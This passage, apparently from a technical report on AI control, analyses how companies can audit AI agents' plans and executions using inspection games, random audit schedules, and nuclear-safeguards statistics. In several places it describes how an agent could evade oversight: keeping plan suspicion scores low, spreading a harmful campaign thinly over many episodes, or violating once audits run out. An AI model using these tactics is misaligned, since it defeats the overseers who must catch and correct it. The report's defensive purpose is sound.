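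Following up false alarms has the same effect on the budget. If reviewers flag 5% of plans and somebody spends an hour investigating each one, the average time per plan rises from 6 minutes to 9. If execution audits need no similar follow-up, the break-even point becomes 12%.

### Giving prevention more weight

So far an attack has counted equally whether the company stopped it or discovered it later. A company dividing its budget may value prevention more. Let $w$ be the value of discovering an attack afterwards, as a fraction of the value of preventing it. Plan audits then win in the worst case when

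$$a > w\,e\,\frac{c_P}{c_E}.$$

With $w = 1$, this is the same as the earlier rule. With $w = 0.5$, execution audits are worth 4% and plan audits 5%, so plan audits are the better choice. They remain better as long as $w$ is below 0.625. With one re-approval per episode, plan audits are worth 2.5%, and this threshold falls to about $w = 0.31$.

The right weight $w$ depends on whether the company can reverse the harm. It is close to 1 for a damaged database with a backup and slightly above 0 for leaked records, since discovering one leak can help the company prevent the next. The company could therefore spend more on auditing plans where agents can send data out, and more on auditing executions where it can undo the damage. A grant without an outside channel would still protect the records much better than either kind of audit.

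### Inspection games

The worst-case figures assume that the agent knows which attacks the company detects least well. Game theorists have studied this situation since the 1960s, at first to help verify arms-control agreements. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch an inspectee who wants to break a rule undetected.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe the simplest version. A violation earns the inspectee a profit $l$ if nobody catches it and costs a fine $f$ if the inspector does. An inspection detects a violation with probability $\lambda$. If the inspector inspects with probability $q$, the violation is worth

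$$(1-\lambda q)\,l - \lambda q f,$$

which is zero when $q = l/(\lambda(l+f))$. Below that rate the inspectee prefers to violate, and above it to comply.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. The inspectee would comply if it were always inspected, making the inspections a waste, and would always violate if it were never inspected. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

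With the 100-hour budget, execution audits catch 8% of attacks, so by this formula they deter an agent only if the fine is at least 11.5 times the profit. Plan audits catch 5% of execution-only attacks, so deterring those takes a fine of at least 19 times the profit. For attacks visible in the plan, a fine of one ninth of the profit is enough. The figure of 11.5 assumes that the agent loses its profit when caught. If the customer records have already been sent out, the attacker keeps them, and the fine must be at least 12.5 times the profit.

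The inspectee can also choose how to violate the rules. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, analyse inspection as a statistical test of data that the inspectee may have manipulated. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues' review of this work, the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate, then picks the test that misses least often when the inspectee uses the violation method hardest for that test to detect. The worst-case estimate uses the same reasoning.

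It can also justify mixing the two kinds of audit. In the table above, execution audits detect both kinds of attack equally well, so they are always the best defence against an agent that adapts. Suppose instead that they recognise only 20% of the attacks that are visible in plans, perhaps because the plan states a purpose that isn't clear from the logged commands. Auditing only executions would then catch 2% of those attacks, which an agent could exploit. By auditing about 67 randomly chosen plans and 93 randomly chosen executions, the company would catch just under 8% of each kind of attack.

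### Committing to a random schedule

An inspector often does better by announcing a policy and sticking to it. The announcement only needs to state probabilities, such as a 10% chance of auditing each execution, so it doesn't tell agents which executions the inspector will pick.

Without such a commitment, heavier penalties may fail to reduce violations. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite an argument by Tsebelis that, in equilibrium, a larger penalty changes how often inspectors enforce the law and not how often people break it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive a similar result for two language models, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to check the answers. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for catching a bad answer, pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each check and loses $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false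 alarm. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is

$$\frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}},$$

which doesn't contain the solver's penalty at all. With values of 10, 1 and 2, for example, 75% of answers are good. The auditor's checking rate equals the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the difference between its reward and its penalty. Doubling that difference halves the checking rate and leaves the 75% unchanged, because the auditor relaxes as soon as the solver has more to lose. An overseer who has committed to a checking rate cannot relax in this way.

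Commitment has a weakness if the inspectee can tell when the inspections have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and an inspectee that sees each inspection. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates the rules in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants.

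Suppose there are ten periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation. Von Stengel's formula gives a 1 in 11 chance of inspection in each of the first nine periods and a 2 in 11 chance in the last. In nine cases out of eleven, the inspection comes before the last period, and an inspectee who has waited for it can then violate the rules safely.

A company can avoid this by giving each execution a separate 10% chance of being audited. The last execution is then as likely to be audited as the first. The company would audit 100 of the 1,000 executions on average, and usually between about 80 and 120, so it needs a little spare time in the budget. Hiding from agents which executions the company has audited would also help.

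Some companies may prefer to adjust their audits in response to events. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an enforcer who commits in advance with one who waits and sets enforcement according to the violations that occur. Committing influences the number of violations, while waiting lets the enforcer match its effort to them. Leshem and Tabbach study cases where enforcement can remedy the harm, as it could for the damaged database with a backup. Waiting offers much less benefit for leaked records, because enforcement can't undo the leak.

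### Whether to spread the effort or concentrate it

In the model so far, every execution audit takes an hour. The company could instead spend its 100 hours auditing all 1,000 executions for 6 minutes each. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, address this choice for an inspector with two inspectees. Their answer depends on the detection function, which gives the chance of detecting a violation for each amount of effort.

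If the function is concave, each extra minute adds less than the one before, so the inspector should split the effort between both inspectees. If it is convex, each extra minute adds more, so the inspector should concentrate on one inspectee, chosen at random. For example, suppose an auditor has 60 minutes for two executions, and a full hour on one of them detects 80% of attacks.

| Detection in 30 minutes | Shape | Spread: 30 minutes each | Concentrate: 60 minutes on one at random |
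|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Concave | 60% | 40% |
| 10% | Convex | 10% | 40% |

The 40% is half of 80% because each execution has an even chance of being audited. The choice must be random because an agent that knew which execution the auditor would examine could attack in the other one.

Detection in execution audits may well be convex in time at first, because an auditor has to work out what an agent was doing before any single command looks wrong, and might detect almost nothing in the first few minutes. Detection in reviews of short plans is more likely to be concave, because a reviewer sees most of what a plan contains on a first reading. These are guesses, which a company could test by giving auditors different amounts of time with planted attacks. For the 1,000 executions, six-minute audits of everything are better than hour-long audits of a tenth if the shorter audits detect more than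 8% of attacks.

Avenhaus and Kilgour also conclude that fixing in advance how inspectors must distribute their effort can be very inefficient. For example, a rule that every execution must get some human review would spread the effort even if the detection function were convex.

### Audit games and the question of punishment

Audit games add a choice of punishment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a defender, such as a hospital, that can audit one of several targets, such as an occasion when an employee opened a patient's record. The defender commits to a probability of auditing each target and to a level of punishment. The attacker learns both and attacks the target with the highest expected benefit. Punishment also harms the defender, because harsh penalties create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity.

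The best policy usually makes several targets equally attractive to the agent. Suppose an agent would gain 6 by leaking customer records or 3 by leaking supplier records, but nothing if the company audits the database it leaks from. The company can audit only one database. If it always audits customer records, the agent leaks supplier records and gains 3. If it audits customer records two thirds of the time and supplier records one third, the agent expects to gain 2 from either leak. Adding a punishment of 3 for getting caught changes the best probabilities to 60% and 40%, and the agent's expected gain falls to 0.6.

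The company has to account for what each auditor can examine. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only certain targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. The same applies to a company whose plan reviewers can't interpret database logs. If only two people can audit executions and each manages one per day, the company can audit at most two per day, however much time the plan reviewers have to spare. A single budget in minutes then overstates how many executions the company can audit, so each group needs its own limit.

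Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may make false claims to get a benefit. They assume that when several equilibria exist, the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In one example, a true claim earns an applicant 1, a false one earns 2, and an audit of a false claim lowers the applicant's payoff by 4. Auditing exactly 25% of the higher claims makes the applicant indifferent, and an indifferent applicant is assumed to lie, so the auditor has to audit slightly more. No rate is exactly optimal, because every rate above 25% works and a slightly lower one would always need fewer audits. Von Stengel's inspectee, in contrast, complies when indifferent.

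It is unclear what would serve as a fine for an AI agent. Agarwal and colleagues use an update to the model's weights during training. They use "incentive" to mean only that training makes some behaviour more likely, not that the model thinks about rewards. They trained a small coding system in which one model wrote programs and another checked them, and they adjusted the rewards during training. This reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternative. The result suggests that penalties can shape a model during training, but it is not evidence that a finished model will behave well because it expects an audit.

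Deterrence may not require calculation. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' main model, people copy others who seem to be doing better instead of working out the best response, so violations become rarer when violators do badly. Training is more like this than like a criminal weighing up a fine. But it also means that the attacks auditors catch affect which attacks remain. If training halved the attacks visible in plans and left execution-only attacks as common as before, plan review would prevent 41% of attacks instead of 56%, even though the reviewers were no less accurate.

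A company that cannot retrain the model it uses can instead withdraw a standing grant, require approval for more actions or audit the agent more often. Von Stengel similarly ends the game at the first detected violation, since an identified violator may then come under much tighter surveillance. These responses reduce later harm whether or not the agent cares about them, but they deter the agent only if it knows about them and has aims beyond the present episode.

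*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a system that informs an agent of its authority, budget, next review and bonus terms in a short record. The software that runs the agent's tools enforces the limits. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a record changes what an agent does.

Without punishment, audits can block or discover attacks but cannot deter a self-interested attacker. Setting the fine to zero in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' formula gives a required inspection rate of $1/\lambda$, which is above 100% unless inspections are perfect. The budget model is still useful in that case because it counts only detections, but results about the size of the fine are not. The cost of punishment does have a clear counterpart in the work a company loses when it withdraws an agent's grant after a false alarm.

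### Letting plan scores direct execution audits

So far the company has chosen executions at random, but plans can help it decide which executions to audit. Suppose a trusted program gives every plan a suspicion score at almost no cost. It gives a high score to 10% of harmless plans, 80% of plans with visible harm and 10% of plans for execution-only attacks. About 100 of the 1,000 episodes then have high scores. Blocking all of them would prevent too much useful work, but the company has enough budget to audit their executions.

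An agent that understands how plans are scored might also write plans that always score low. The table shows the chance of catching each kind of attack with 100 execution audits.

| Use of 100 execution audits | Visible in the plan | Only in execution | Plan always scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on high scores | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| 50 on high scores, 50 at random from the rest | 33% | 8% | 4.4% |
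| All at random | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Choosing every audit by score catches eight times as many visible attacks as random selection. It catches no more execution-only attacks than random selection, because the score contains no information about them. An agent that can keep its score low would also never be audited, which is the main reason to keep some audits random.

Results for networks support this. In *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017) consider a company that can move a few detectors around a gas pipeline network while an attacker chooses where to strike. They analyse the case where the attacker can spread attacks across the network. In every equilibrium, both sides choose at random and every part of the network has some chance of inspection. In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan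 (2024) find that the defender still randomises when detectors work better in some places than others, much as audits detect some attacks better than others.

Programs that choose what to audit already exist for AI agents. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* includes one that picks the audits with the greatest expected reduction in misses per unit of audit budget, but also randomises its choices, because an agent trying to game the system can avoid predictable audits entirely. *BRA-Audit* (2026) chooses audit points in multi-agent systems, prioritising influential steps and agents that have gone a long time without an audit. Selection can fail even when no agent is trying to exploit it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) examined ten harmful runs that its system caught only when it audited every action. In five of them, the selection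 rules had skipped the action that mattered.

Random audits also let the company measure how much harm occurs. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate random and targeted audit programmes for this reason. As *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains, the IRS uses random audits to estimate how many taxpayers break the rules and to train the model that predicts who will, and targeted audits to check returns that look suspicious. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and neglect areas of known non-compliance. The burden matters less for agents, since auditing a finished execution doesn't delay the work, but random audits still use budget that could go to targeted ones.

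Suppose that the company uses the mixed policy in the table and finds five harmful executions among the 50 audited episodes with high scores and one among the 50 other audited episodes. Each audit in the high-score group represents 2 episodes, and each audit in the other group represents 18. The weighted estimate is therefore $5 \times 2 + 1 \times 18 = 28$ harmful episodes out of 1,000, or 35 after allowing for auditors who miss a fifth. The unweighted rate of 6% is too high because the company audited a larger share of the high-scoring episodes. If it had audited only those, it would have had no estimate for the other 900.

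Fifty random audits still give a rough estimate. If they had found no harmful episodes, up to about 7% of the other 900, or about 65 episodes, could be harmful at the usual 95% confidence level.

The company can decide how many random audits to keep by setting a minimum chance of catching a low-scoring attack. A 5% minimum requires 57 random audits among the 900 low-scoring episodes. The remaining 43 audits can go to high-scoring episodes, and together they catch about 29% of the attacks visible in plans.

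## Safety estimates when harm is spread over many episodes

The detection probabilities so far apply to one episode at a time. They may understate how well audits work against a campaign that needs twenty episodes, because auditors get twenty chances to find something. They may also overstate it, because each episode may contain only a twentieth of the harm, which could make it harder to detect. Evaluators need to know which effect is larger before they base a safety claim on a per-episode detection rate.

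### Twenty chances to catch one campaign

Suppose a campaign needs $k$ episodes, and the company ends it as soon as an audit flags any one of them. If every episode has the same detection probability $d$ and the audits succeed or fail independently, the chance of missing the whole campaign is

$$(1-d)^k.$$

With the 100-hour budget, random execution audits caught 8% of attacks. The same audits catch 81% of campaigns spread over 20 episodes ($1 - 0.92^{20}$).

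That figure assumes auditors recognise a small part of an attack as easily as a complete one. If each part is only one-twentieth as detectable, $d$ falls to 0.4% and the company catches about 8% of campaigns, which is no better than if the agent had done everything in one episode. The table shows four ways detectability could depend on the amount of harm.

| As the harm per episode shrinks to a twentieth, detection | Detection per episode | Campaigns caught |
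|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 8% | 81% |
| Falls with the square root of the harm | 1.8% | 30% |
| Falls in proportion to the harm | 0.4% | 8% |
| Falls with the square of the harm | 0.02% | 0.4% |

In general, let $g(m)$ be the chance of detecting harm of size $m$ in one episode. Dividing a total harm $M$ equally among $k$ episodes makes detection less likely if

$$\left(1 - g(M/k)\right)^k > 1 - g(M).$$

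When the probabilities are small, this means roughly that each part is less than $1/k$ as detectable as the whole. The exact break-even point in the example is 0.42% per episode. The chance of detecting altered customer records may fall below such a point if the changes look like copying errors. A message to an unknown outside address probably looks equally wrong whether it contains ten records or a thousand. A company can measure how detection depends on the amount of harm by planting test attacks of several sizes. If it plants only large ones, it learns nothing about $g$ for small amounts of harm.

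The formula also assumes auditors' mistakes are unrelated. The 8% came from auditing 10% of executions and recognising 80% of the harmful ones. Suppose auditors always recognise four of five kinds of attack and never the fifth, and each campaign uses only one kind. The company catches 70% of 20-episode campaigns instead of 81%, and it can never catch more than 80%, however many episodes they take.

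A campaign does some of its harm before auditors catch it. Even if auditors examine each selected execution as soon as it ends, a 20-episode campaign completes about ten episodes on average, counting campaigns that are never caught. The company therefore catches 81% of campaigns but prevents only about half of the harm.

### Standing grants and lost chances of detection

An overseer who approves each episode separately gets repeated chances to catch a harmful campaign. Suppose a campaign takes ten episodes, each review independently has a 30% chance of flagging it, and any flag ends the campaign. The overseer then misses $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of campaigns. If the overseer instead reviews one standing grant that covers all ten episodes, with the same 30% chance of flagging the campaign, the overseer misses 70%. A single review would need a 97% chance of flagging the campaign to match the ten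 separate reviews.

The company could compromise by making the grant expire.

| Episodes covered by each review | Reviews per campaign | Campaigns missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 2 | 49% |
| 2 | 5 | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.8% |

These figures overstate the benefit of renewal if reviewers only read the same grant again. Suppose half of all harmful grants look harmless to every reviewer, and reviewers flag the other half 60% of the time. The average detection probability is still 30%, but ten reviews miss 50% of campaigns. Renewal helps more if reviewers also check what agents have done under the grant since the last review.

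Execution audits supply the same kind of new evidence. If the company keeps the standing grant but audits executions with an 8% chance of detection in each episode, it misses $0.7 \times 0.92^{10}$, or 30%, of campaigns. Most of the improvement comes from catching campaigns after some harm has occurred. The company can use some of the review time that the standing grant saves for these audits.

### Material balances in nuclear safeguards

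So far each audit has ended in a flag or no flag, and the company has ignored evidence too weak to flag. It could instead add up this evidence over many episodes. Nuclear inspectors have a well-developed theory for this, because a country could remove plutonium from a civilian plant all at once or a little at a time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. One of its methods is material accountancy, which resembles checking a shop's stock against its sales. For each period, inspectors compute a material balance:

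$$\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

With perfect measurements, the balance would equal the amount missing. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors raise an alarm only if the balance exceeds a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a threshold of $1.645\sigma$ gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of detecting a loss $M$ is then

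$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. A loss of $3.3\sigma$ gives 95% detection.

*Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a large plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3%, or 24 kg. A loss would have to reach $3.3\sigma$, about 79 kg in a year, to have a 95% chance of being detected (the paper prints 92 kg, but $3.3 \times 24$ is 79). The IAEA wants to detect a loss of 8 kg. By the formula above, a yearly balance would detect a loss of that size only 9% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

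Inspectors also care about how quickly they detect a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the IAEA's definition of detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. At the time, the agency's goals were one month, three months or one year, depending on the type of material. A yearly balance cannot meet a one-month goal, so plants may also take stock during the year.

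### Testing the total or testing each period

*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which the whole loss occurs in one period, from protracted diversion, in which the loss is spread over the whole time. For example, inspectors might face nine periods with independent errors of equal size and a total loss of three times the standard deviation of a single balance, and allow a 5% chance of any false alarm over all nine.

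If they knew in advance which period to test, they would detect an abrupt loss 91% of the time. Since they don't, they can either test all nine balances separately or test the sum.

| Test | Whole loss in one period | Loss spread evenly over nine periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate tests | 69% | 12% |
| One test of the total | 26% | 26% |

The separate tests need a higher threshold, about $2.53\sigma$ instead of $1.645\sigma$, because nine tests give nine chances of a false alarm. An evenly spread loss adds only $\sigma/3$ to each balance, so it seldom reaches that threshold. Over all nine balances, the loss adds up to $3\sigma$, and the standard deviation of the total is also $\sqrt{9}\,\sigma = 3\sigma$ because the independent errors partly cancel. The loss is therefore one standard deviation of the total, and a single test of the total detects it with probability $\Phi(1 - 1.645)$,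 or 26%.

Separate tests are much better than a test of the total at detecting an abrupt loss, but a diverter who knows the test can spread the loss out and reduce the chance of detection to 12%. Changing the timing doesn't help the diverter against the test of the total. Avenhaus proves that no other test with the same false-alarm rate can guarantee a higher chance of detection.

The proof has two steps, which are simple in this example. The first is that the total has the same distribution however the diverter divides the loss, so testing it guarantees 26%. The second is that no test does better when the diverter takes the same amount $m$ in every period. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, states that the best test for a known pattern compares the probability of the observed balances with and without the loss. For balances $z_1, \dots, z_9$ that ratio is

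$$\exp\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} z_i - \frac{9m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on the sum of the balances. The best test against equal losses is therefore the test of the total, and it detects them 26% of the time. Since every other test does at most that well against this one pattern, none can guarantee more than 26%.

Avenhaus's general theorem shows that testing the total is still best when errors are unequal or correlated. The worst pattern of losses is then usually uneven, with the largest losses in the periods whose balances vary most closely with the total. The theorem assumes normally distributed errors with known variances and a fixed total loss. It does not require values for a successful diversion or a false accusation, because Avenhaus shows that these don't affect the choice of test once the inspector has fixed the false-alarm rate.

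Avenhaus finds no comparably simple best test for a diverter who must take everything in a single period chosen at random. The total would be a poor choice in that case, since in the table it detects an abrupt loss 26% of the time, compared with 69% for the separate tests.

### The price of an early answer

The test of the total gives no result until the last period ends. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, describe a conflict between detecting a loss with high probability, which favours testing as late as possible, and detecting it early, which requires tests along the way. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely.

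One compromise is to test the running total after every period. The threshold has to be a little higher to allow for the extra tests, but the drop in sensitivity can be small. In a two-period example from Avenhaus and colleagues, a single test of the total detects a given loss 95% of the time. Testing the running total after each period detects the same loss 93.6% of the time if it is evenly spread and 92.6% if it all occurs in the second period.

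A running total has the disadvantage that errors from early periods stay in it. If a loss begins in period 40, the total already contains the errors of 39 harmless periods. Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954, deals with this by restarting whenever the evidence disappears. It updates a score $S$ after each period:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - k).$$

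Here $y_t$ is the new balance in standard deviations, adjusted for what the earlier balances predict, and $k$ is a small allowance, often 0.5. The inspector raises an alarm when $S$ passes a threshold. For example, if $k$ is 0.5, $S$ starts at zero and the balances are 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.4, the scores are 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.9. None of these balances is alarming alone, but the score keeps rising. A few balances near zero would lower it.

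Burr and colleagues compared Page's test with a test of each year's total, for losses measured in standard deviations of the yearly balance.

| Loss | Yearly test | Page's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3, all in one balance period | 95% | 99% |
| 1.65, all in one balance period | 50% | 96% |
| 3.3, spread over twelve months that fall half in one year and half in the next | 75% | 79% |

The last row shows a weakness of fixed reporting periods. Each yearly test covers only half of the loss and detects it 50% of the time, so the two together detect it 75% of the time. A single test of the twelve months containing the whole loss would have detected it 95% of the time. Burr and colleagues recommend running a yearly test and Page's test together, which detected 88% of these losses in their simulations. The paper gives the detection rate for Page's test alone as 79% in one place and 89% in another, so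 it is unclear how much the yearly test adds.

Page's test has no fixed end, so if it runs long enough it will almost certainly give a false alarm. Its users therefore set the average time between false alarms instead of a total false-alarm probability. Burr and colleagues use 20 years, or about a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. A company that tests agents' work continuously would also have to state its false-alarm rate per month or per year, because a rate per test doesn't show how often somebody will have to investigate.

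### When errors do not cancel

Pooling works well in the nine-period example because the errors are independent. In a real plant, a scale that reads slightly high does so in every period, and its errors add up just as a steady loss would.

Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, simulated a simple process in which a single balance had a standard deviation of 0.24. The total of 25 balances had a standard deviation of 3.61 because the balances shared errors, compared with 1.2 if they had been independent. A loss of 0.735, three standard deviations of one balance, would be detectable in the total only 7% of the time.

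Argentesi and colleagues instead tested all 325 runs of consecutive balances, from single periods to the full 25. They kept the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and detected this loss 53% of the time when it occurred in a single period. An inspector who knew the right period would have detected it 91% of the time, so not knowing the period lowered the detection rate by 38 percentage points.

Avenhaus and colleagues studied a much larger case, a model plant with 60 periods of five working days each. They assumed nobody recalibrated the instruments. The table compares two of their tests on losses in only some periods and on a constant loss in every period.

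| Loss | Test of the running total | Page's test on adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, in 8 to 40 of the 60 periods | 6–12% | 94.5% or more |
| 50 kg, equal in every period | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg, equal in every period | 90% | 26% |

Page's test found nearly all the losses that started or stopped during the 60 periods. It detected a constant loss of the same size hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm if there were no loss, because a constant loss looks like the error from a badly calibrated instrument. When a loss began in the first period and ended in the fortieth, the test gave little sign of it until the change back to normal revealed it.

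Better measurement would have improved detection more than a better test. With the shared errors, the total balance over 60 periods had a standard deviation of 154 kg. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that recalibrating after every period would reduce this to 20.8 kg, if the shared errors in measuring the stock are neglected. By the earlier formula, the chance of detecting a constant loss of 50 kg would then rise from 9% to 78%.

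They conclude that no test is best for every pattern, and suggest combining a test based on the total with one based on adjusted balances. Inspectors can control false alarms by splitting the allowed false alarm rate between the two tests, for example 2.5% each.

Frequent balances can still be very valuable. *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method* (Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis, 1985) found in simulations that frequent balances could improve both the detectable amount and the detection time by a factor of 10 to 20 over yearly balances, but only under certain operating conditions and for some patterns of loss. The theorem about the total doesn't contradict this result, because it concerns the pattern that is hardest to detect.

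The same choice arises when losses are spread over places instead of periods. Burr and colleagues simulated a plant with 13 vessels, computed a score for each vessel and one for the whole plant, and based the alarm on either the largest score or the average. The largest score worked better when the loss came from one vessel, and the average when it came from all 13. They accept tuning a system to the most important loss patterns as long as it keeps some chance of detecting each of the others. A company follows a similar principle when it keeps some random audits alongside targeted ones.

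### Adding up evidence about agents

A company can use the same method when it has something to count. The agent described earlier alters forty customer records in each of ten migrations. Suppose that accidental copying errors affect an average of 100 records per migration, with a standard deviation of 40, and that the error counts are independent and roughly normal. The alterations raise each migration's expected count by one standard deviation. If each approach has a 5% overall chance of a false alarm, testing the ten migrations separately detects the alterations 45% of the time, while testing their total detects them 94% of the time.

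The 94% chance of detection depends on knowing the normal error rate. If the company's figure of 100 had a standard deviation of 20 records, any error in it would be repeated in all ten migrations, and the chance of detection would fall to 52% after raising the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%. The company could recalibrate by auditing a few migrations completely. If it took its figure from a period when the campaign was already running, it would treat the altered records as normal.

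The company also has to add up the right episodes. This is harder than in a nuclear plant, which has a known boundary, because a campaign might involve several agents, grants and databases. If the ten harmful migrations are among 1,000 and the company tests only the total for all 1,000, it detects the campaign 9% of the time, because the other 990 migrations add errors but no evidence of the campaign. It could keep separate totals for each grant, database and outside recipient, but every additional total uses up some of the false-alarm allowance.

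Many harms can't be detected by checking a balance, the way missing plutonium can. When an agent sends a customer record elsewhere, the record is still in the database, so counting the records afterwards won't show that it was sent. The company can count what went out through a recorded channel, but this works only if the channel's records are complete.

| What the company wants to protect | Is there something to balance? |
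|---|---|
| Money an agent may spend | Yes, budgets and payments should agree |
| Number of records in a migration | Yes, the two databases should agree |
| Correctness of records | Partly, by comparing a sample with the originals |
| Secrecy of records | No, copying leaves the originals unchanged |
| Quality of advice or program code | No, there is no agreed quantity to measure |

Even when something can be counted, the amount may not measure the harm. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount whether it was taken in one week or over forty, but one leaked password may do more harm than 10,000 leaked addresses, and leaking a second copy of a record may do no further harm. The theorem about the total also assumes that the diverter needs a particular amount, while an agent might have achieved its aim after the first episode.

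An agent's errors are also less predictable than a scale's. Safeguards specialists know a great deal about a scale's errors, which change slowly. An agent's errors may change whenever the company switches models or gives it a different kind of task, and a few bad episodes may account for most of them. The normal distribution would then predict false alarms poorly, and the company would have to set its thresholds from its own records of harmless work.

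Finally, Avenhaus and colleagues assume that nobody has falsified the plant's accounting data, and they note that inspectors would have to verify this in practice. For the migration, the corresponding check is to count records with a trusted program instead of relying on the agent's final report.

### What 300 clean episodes prove

Evaluators have to estimate miss rates from tests, and here too they have to decide what they are counting. Suppose an overseer catches the attack in every one of $n$ independent test episodes. The true miss rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

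$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 episodes, the bound on the miss rate is 1.0%. But if those episodes form ten campaigns of 30, and the overseer either understands a campaign or misses it entirely, the test contains only ten independent results, and the bound on the miss rate per campaign is 26%. A bound of 1% would require 299 campaigns, or nearly 9,000 episodes.

Real tests are usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians measure this with an intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if episodes in the same campaign are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. With 30 episodes per campaign, 300 episodes give about as much information as $300/(1 + 29\rho)$ independent ones.

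| Correlation within campaigns | Equivalent independent episodes | Approximate 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly quadruples the bound. Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because all the results are the same. They would have to estimate it from other tests, or use the bound for ten campaigns to be safe.

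This also affects tests that aren't about campaigns. If researchers write ten attacks and have a program produce thirty variants of each, an overseer who recognises one variant of an attack will probably recognise most of the others. The 300 variants then provide much less evidence than 300 separately designed attacks would.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a "missed campaign". Suppose the episodes are independent and the miss rate is at the 1.0% bound. If one flag is enough to end a campaign, the campaign is missed only when all 30 episodes are missed, and the chance of that is practically zero. If a single missed episode is enough to do the harm, the chance of at least one miss is 26%, the same number as before, because $(0.05^{1/300})^{30} = 0.05^{1/10}$. Assuming independence therefore greatly lowers the bound for the first kind of campaign but doesn't change it for the second.

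Standing grants provide the least evidence. An overseer who correctly rejects one harmful grant that would have covered 500 episodes has made only one correct decision, which leaves the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at 95%. To test how well overseers review grants, evaluators need many different grants, however many episodes each one covers.

### The unit in a safety claim

Anyone who claims that "the overseer misses at most 1% of attacks" should specify whether an attack is an action, an episode, a campaign or a grant. The right unit is the smallest one that can cause the harm in question. If one episode can leak the whole customer database, the miss rate should be per episode. If harm builds up over several episodes, the rate should be per campaign, reported with the number of episodes in the campaign and how the harm is divided among them. If overseers approve standing grants, the rate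 should be per grant, reported with the largest number of episodes a grant can cover.

The IAEA's goals are a useful model for the rest of the claim. According to Cochran, its advisers said four quantities needed numbers: the amount of material that matters, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. They offered their figures as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. A company could aim to catch 80% of campaigns that alter 400 customer records over as many as 20 episodes, within a month of the first alteration, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year.

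The time limit can considerably change how much auditing such a goal requires. Auditing 10% of executions catches 81% of 20-episode campaigns if every episode is as detectable as a complete attack. To catch the same share within the first five episodes, the company would have to audit about 35% of executions.

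## Experiments on plan review and on whether execution follows approval

The calculations so far used the hypothetical assumptions that a plan reviewer flags 90% of visibly harmful plans and that 40% of attacks leave no sign in the plan. Researchers have begun to measure how well people tell good plans from bad ones and how closely agents keep to a plan or an approval, both of which bear on these figures. Most of this work concerns honest mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about agents that intend harm.

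### How well people judge plans

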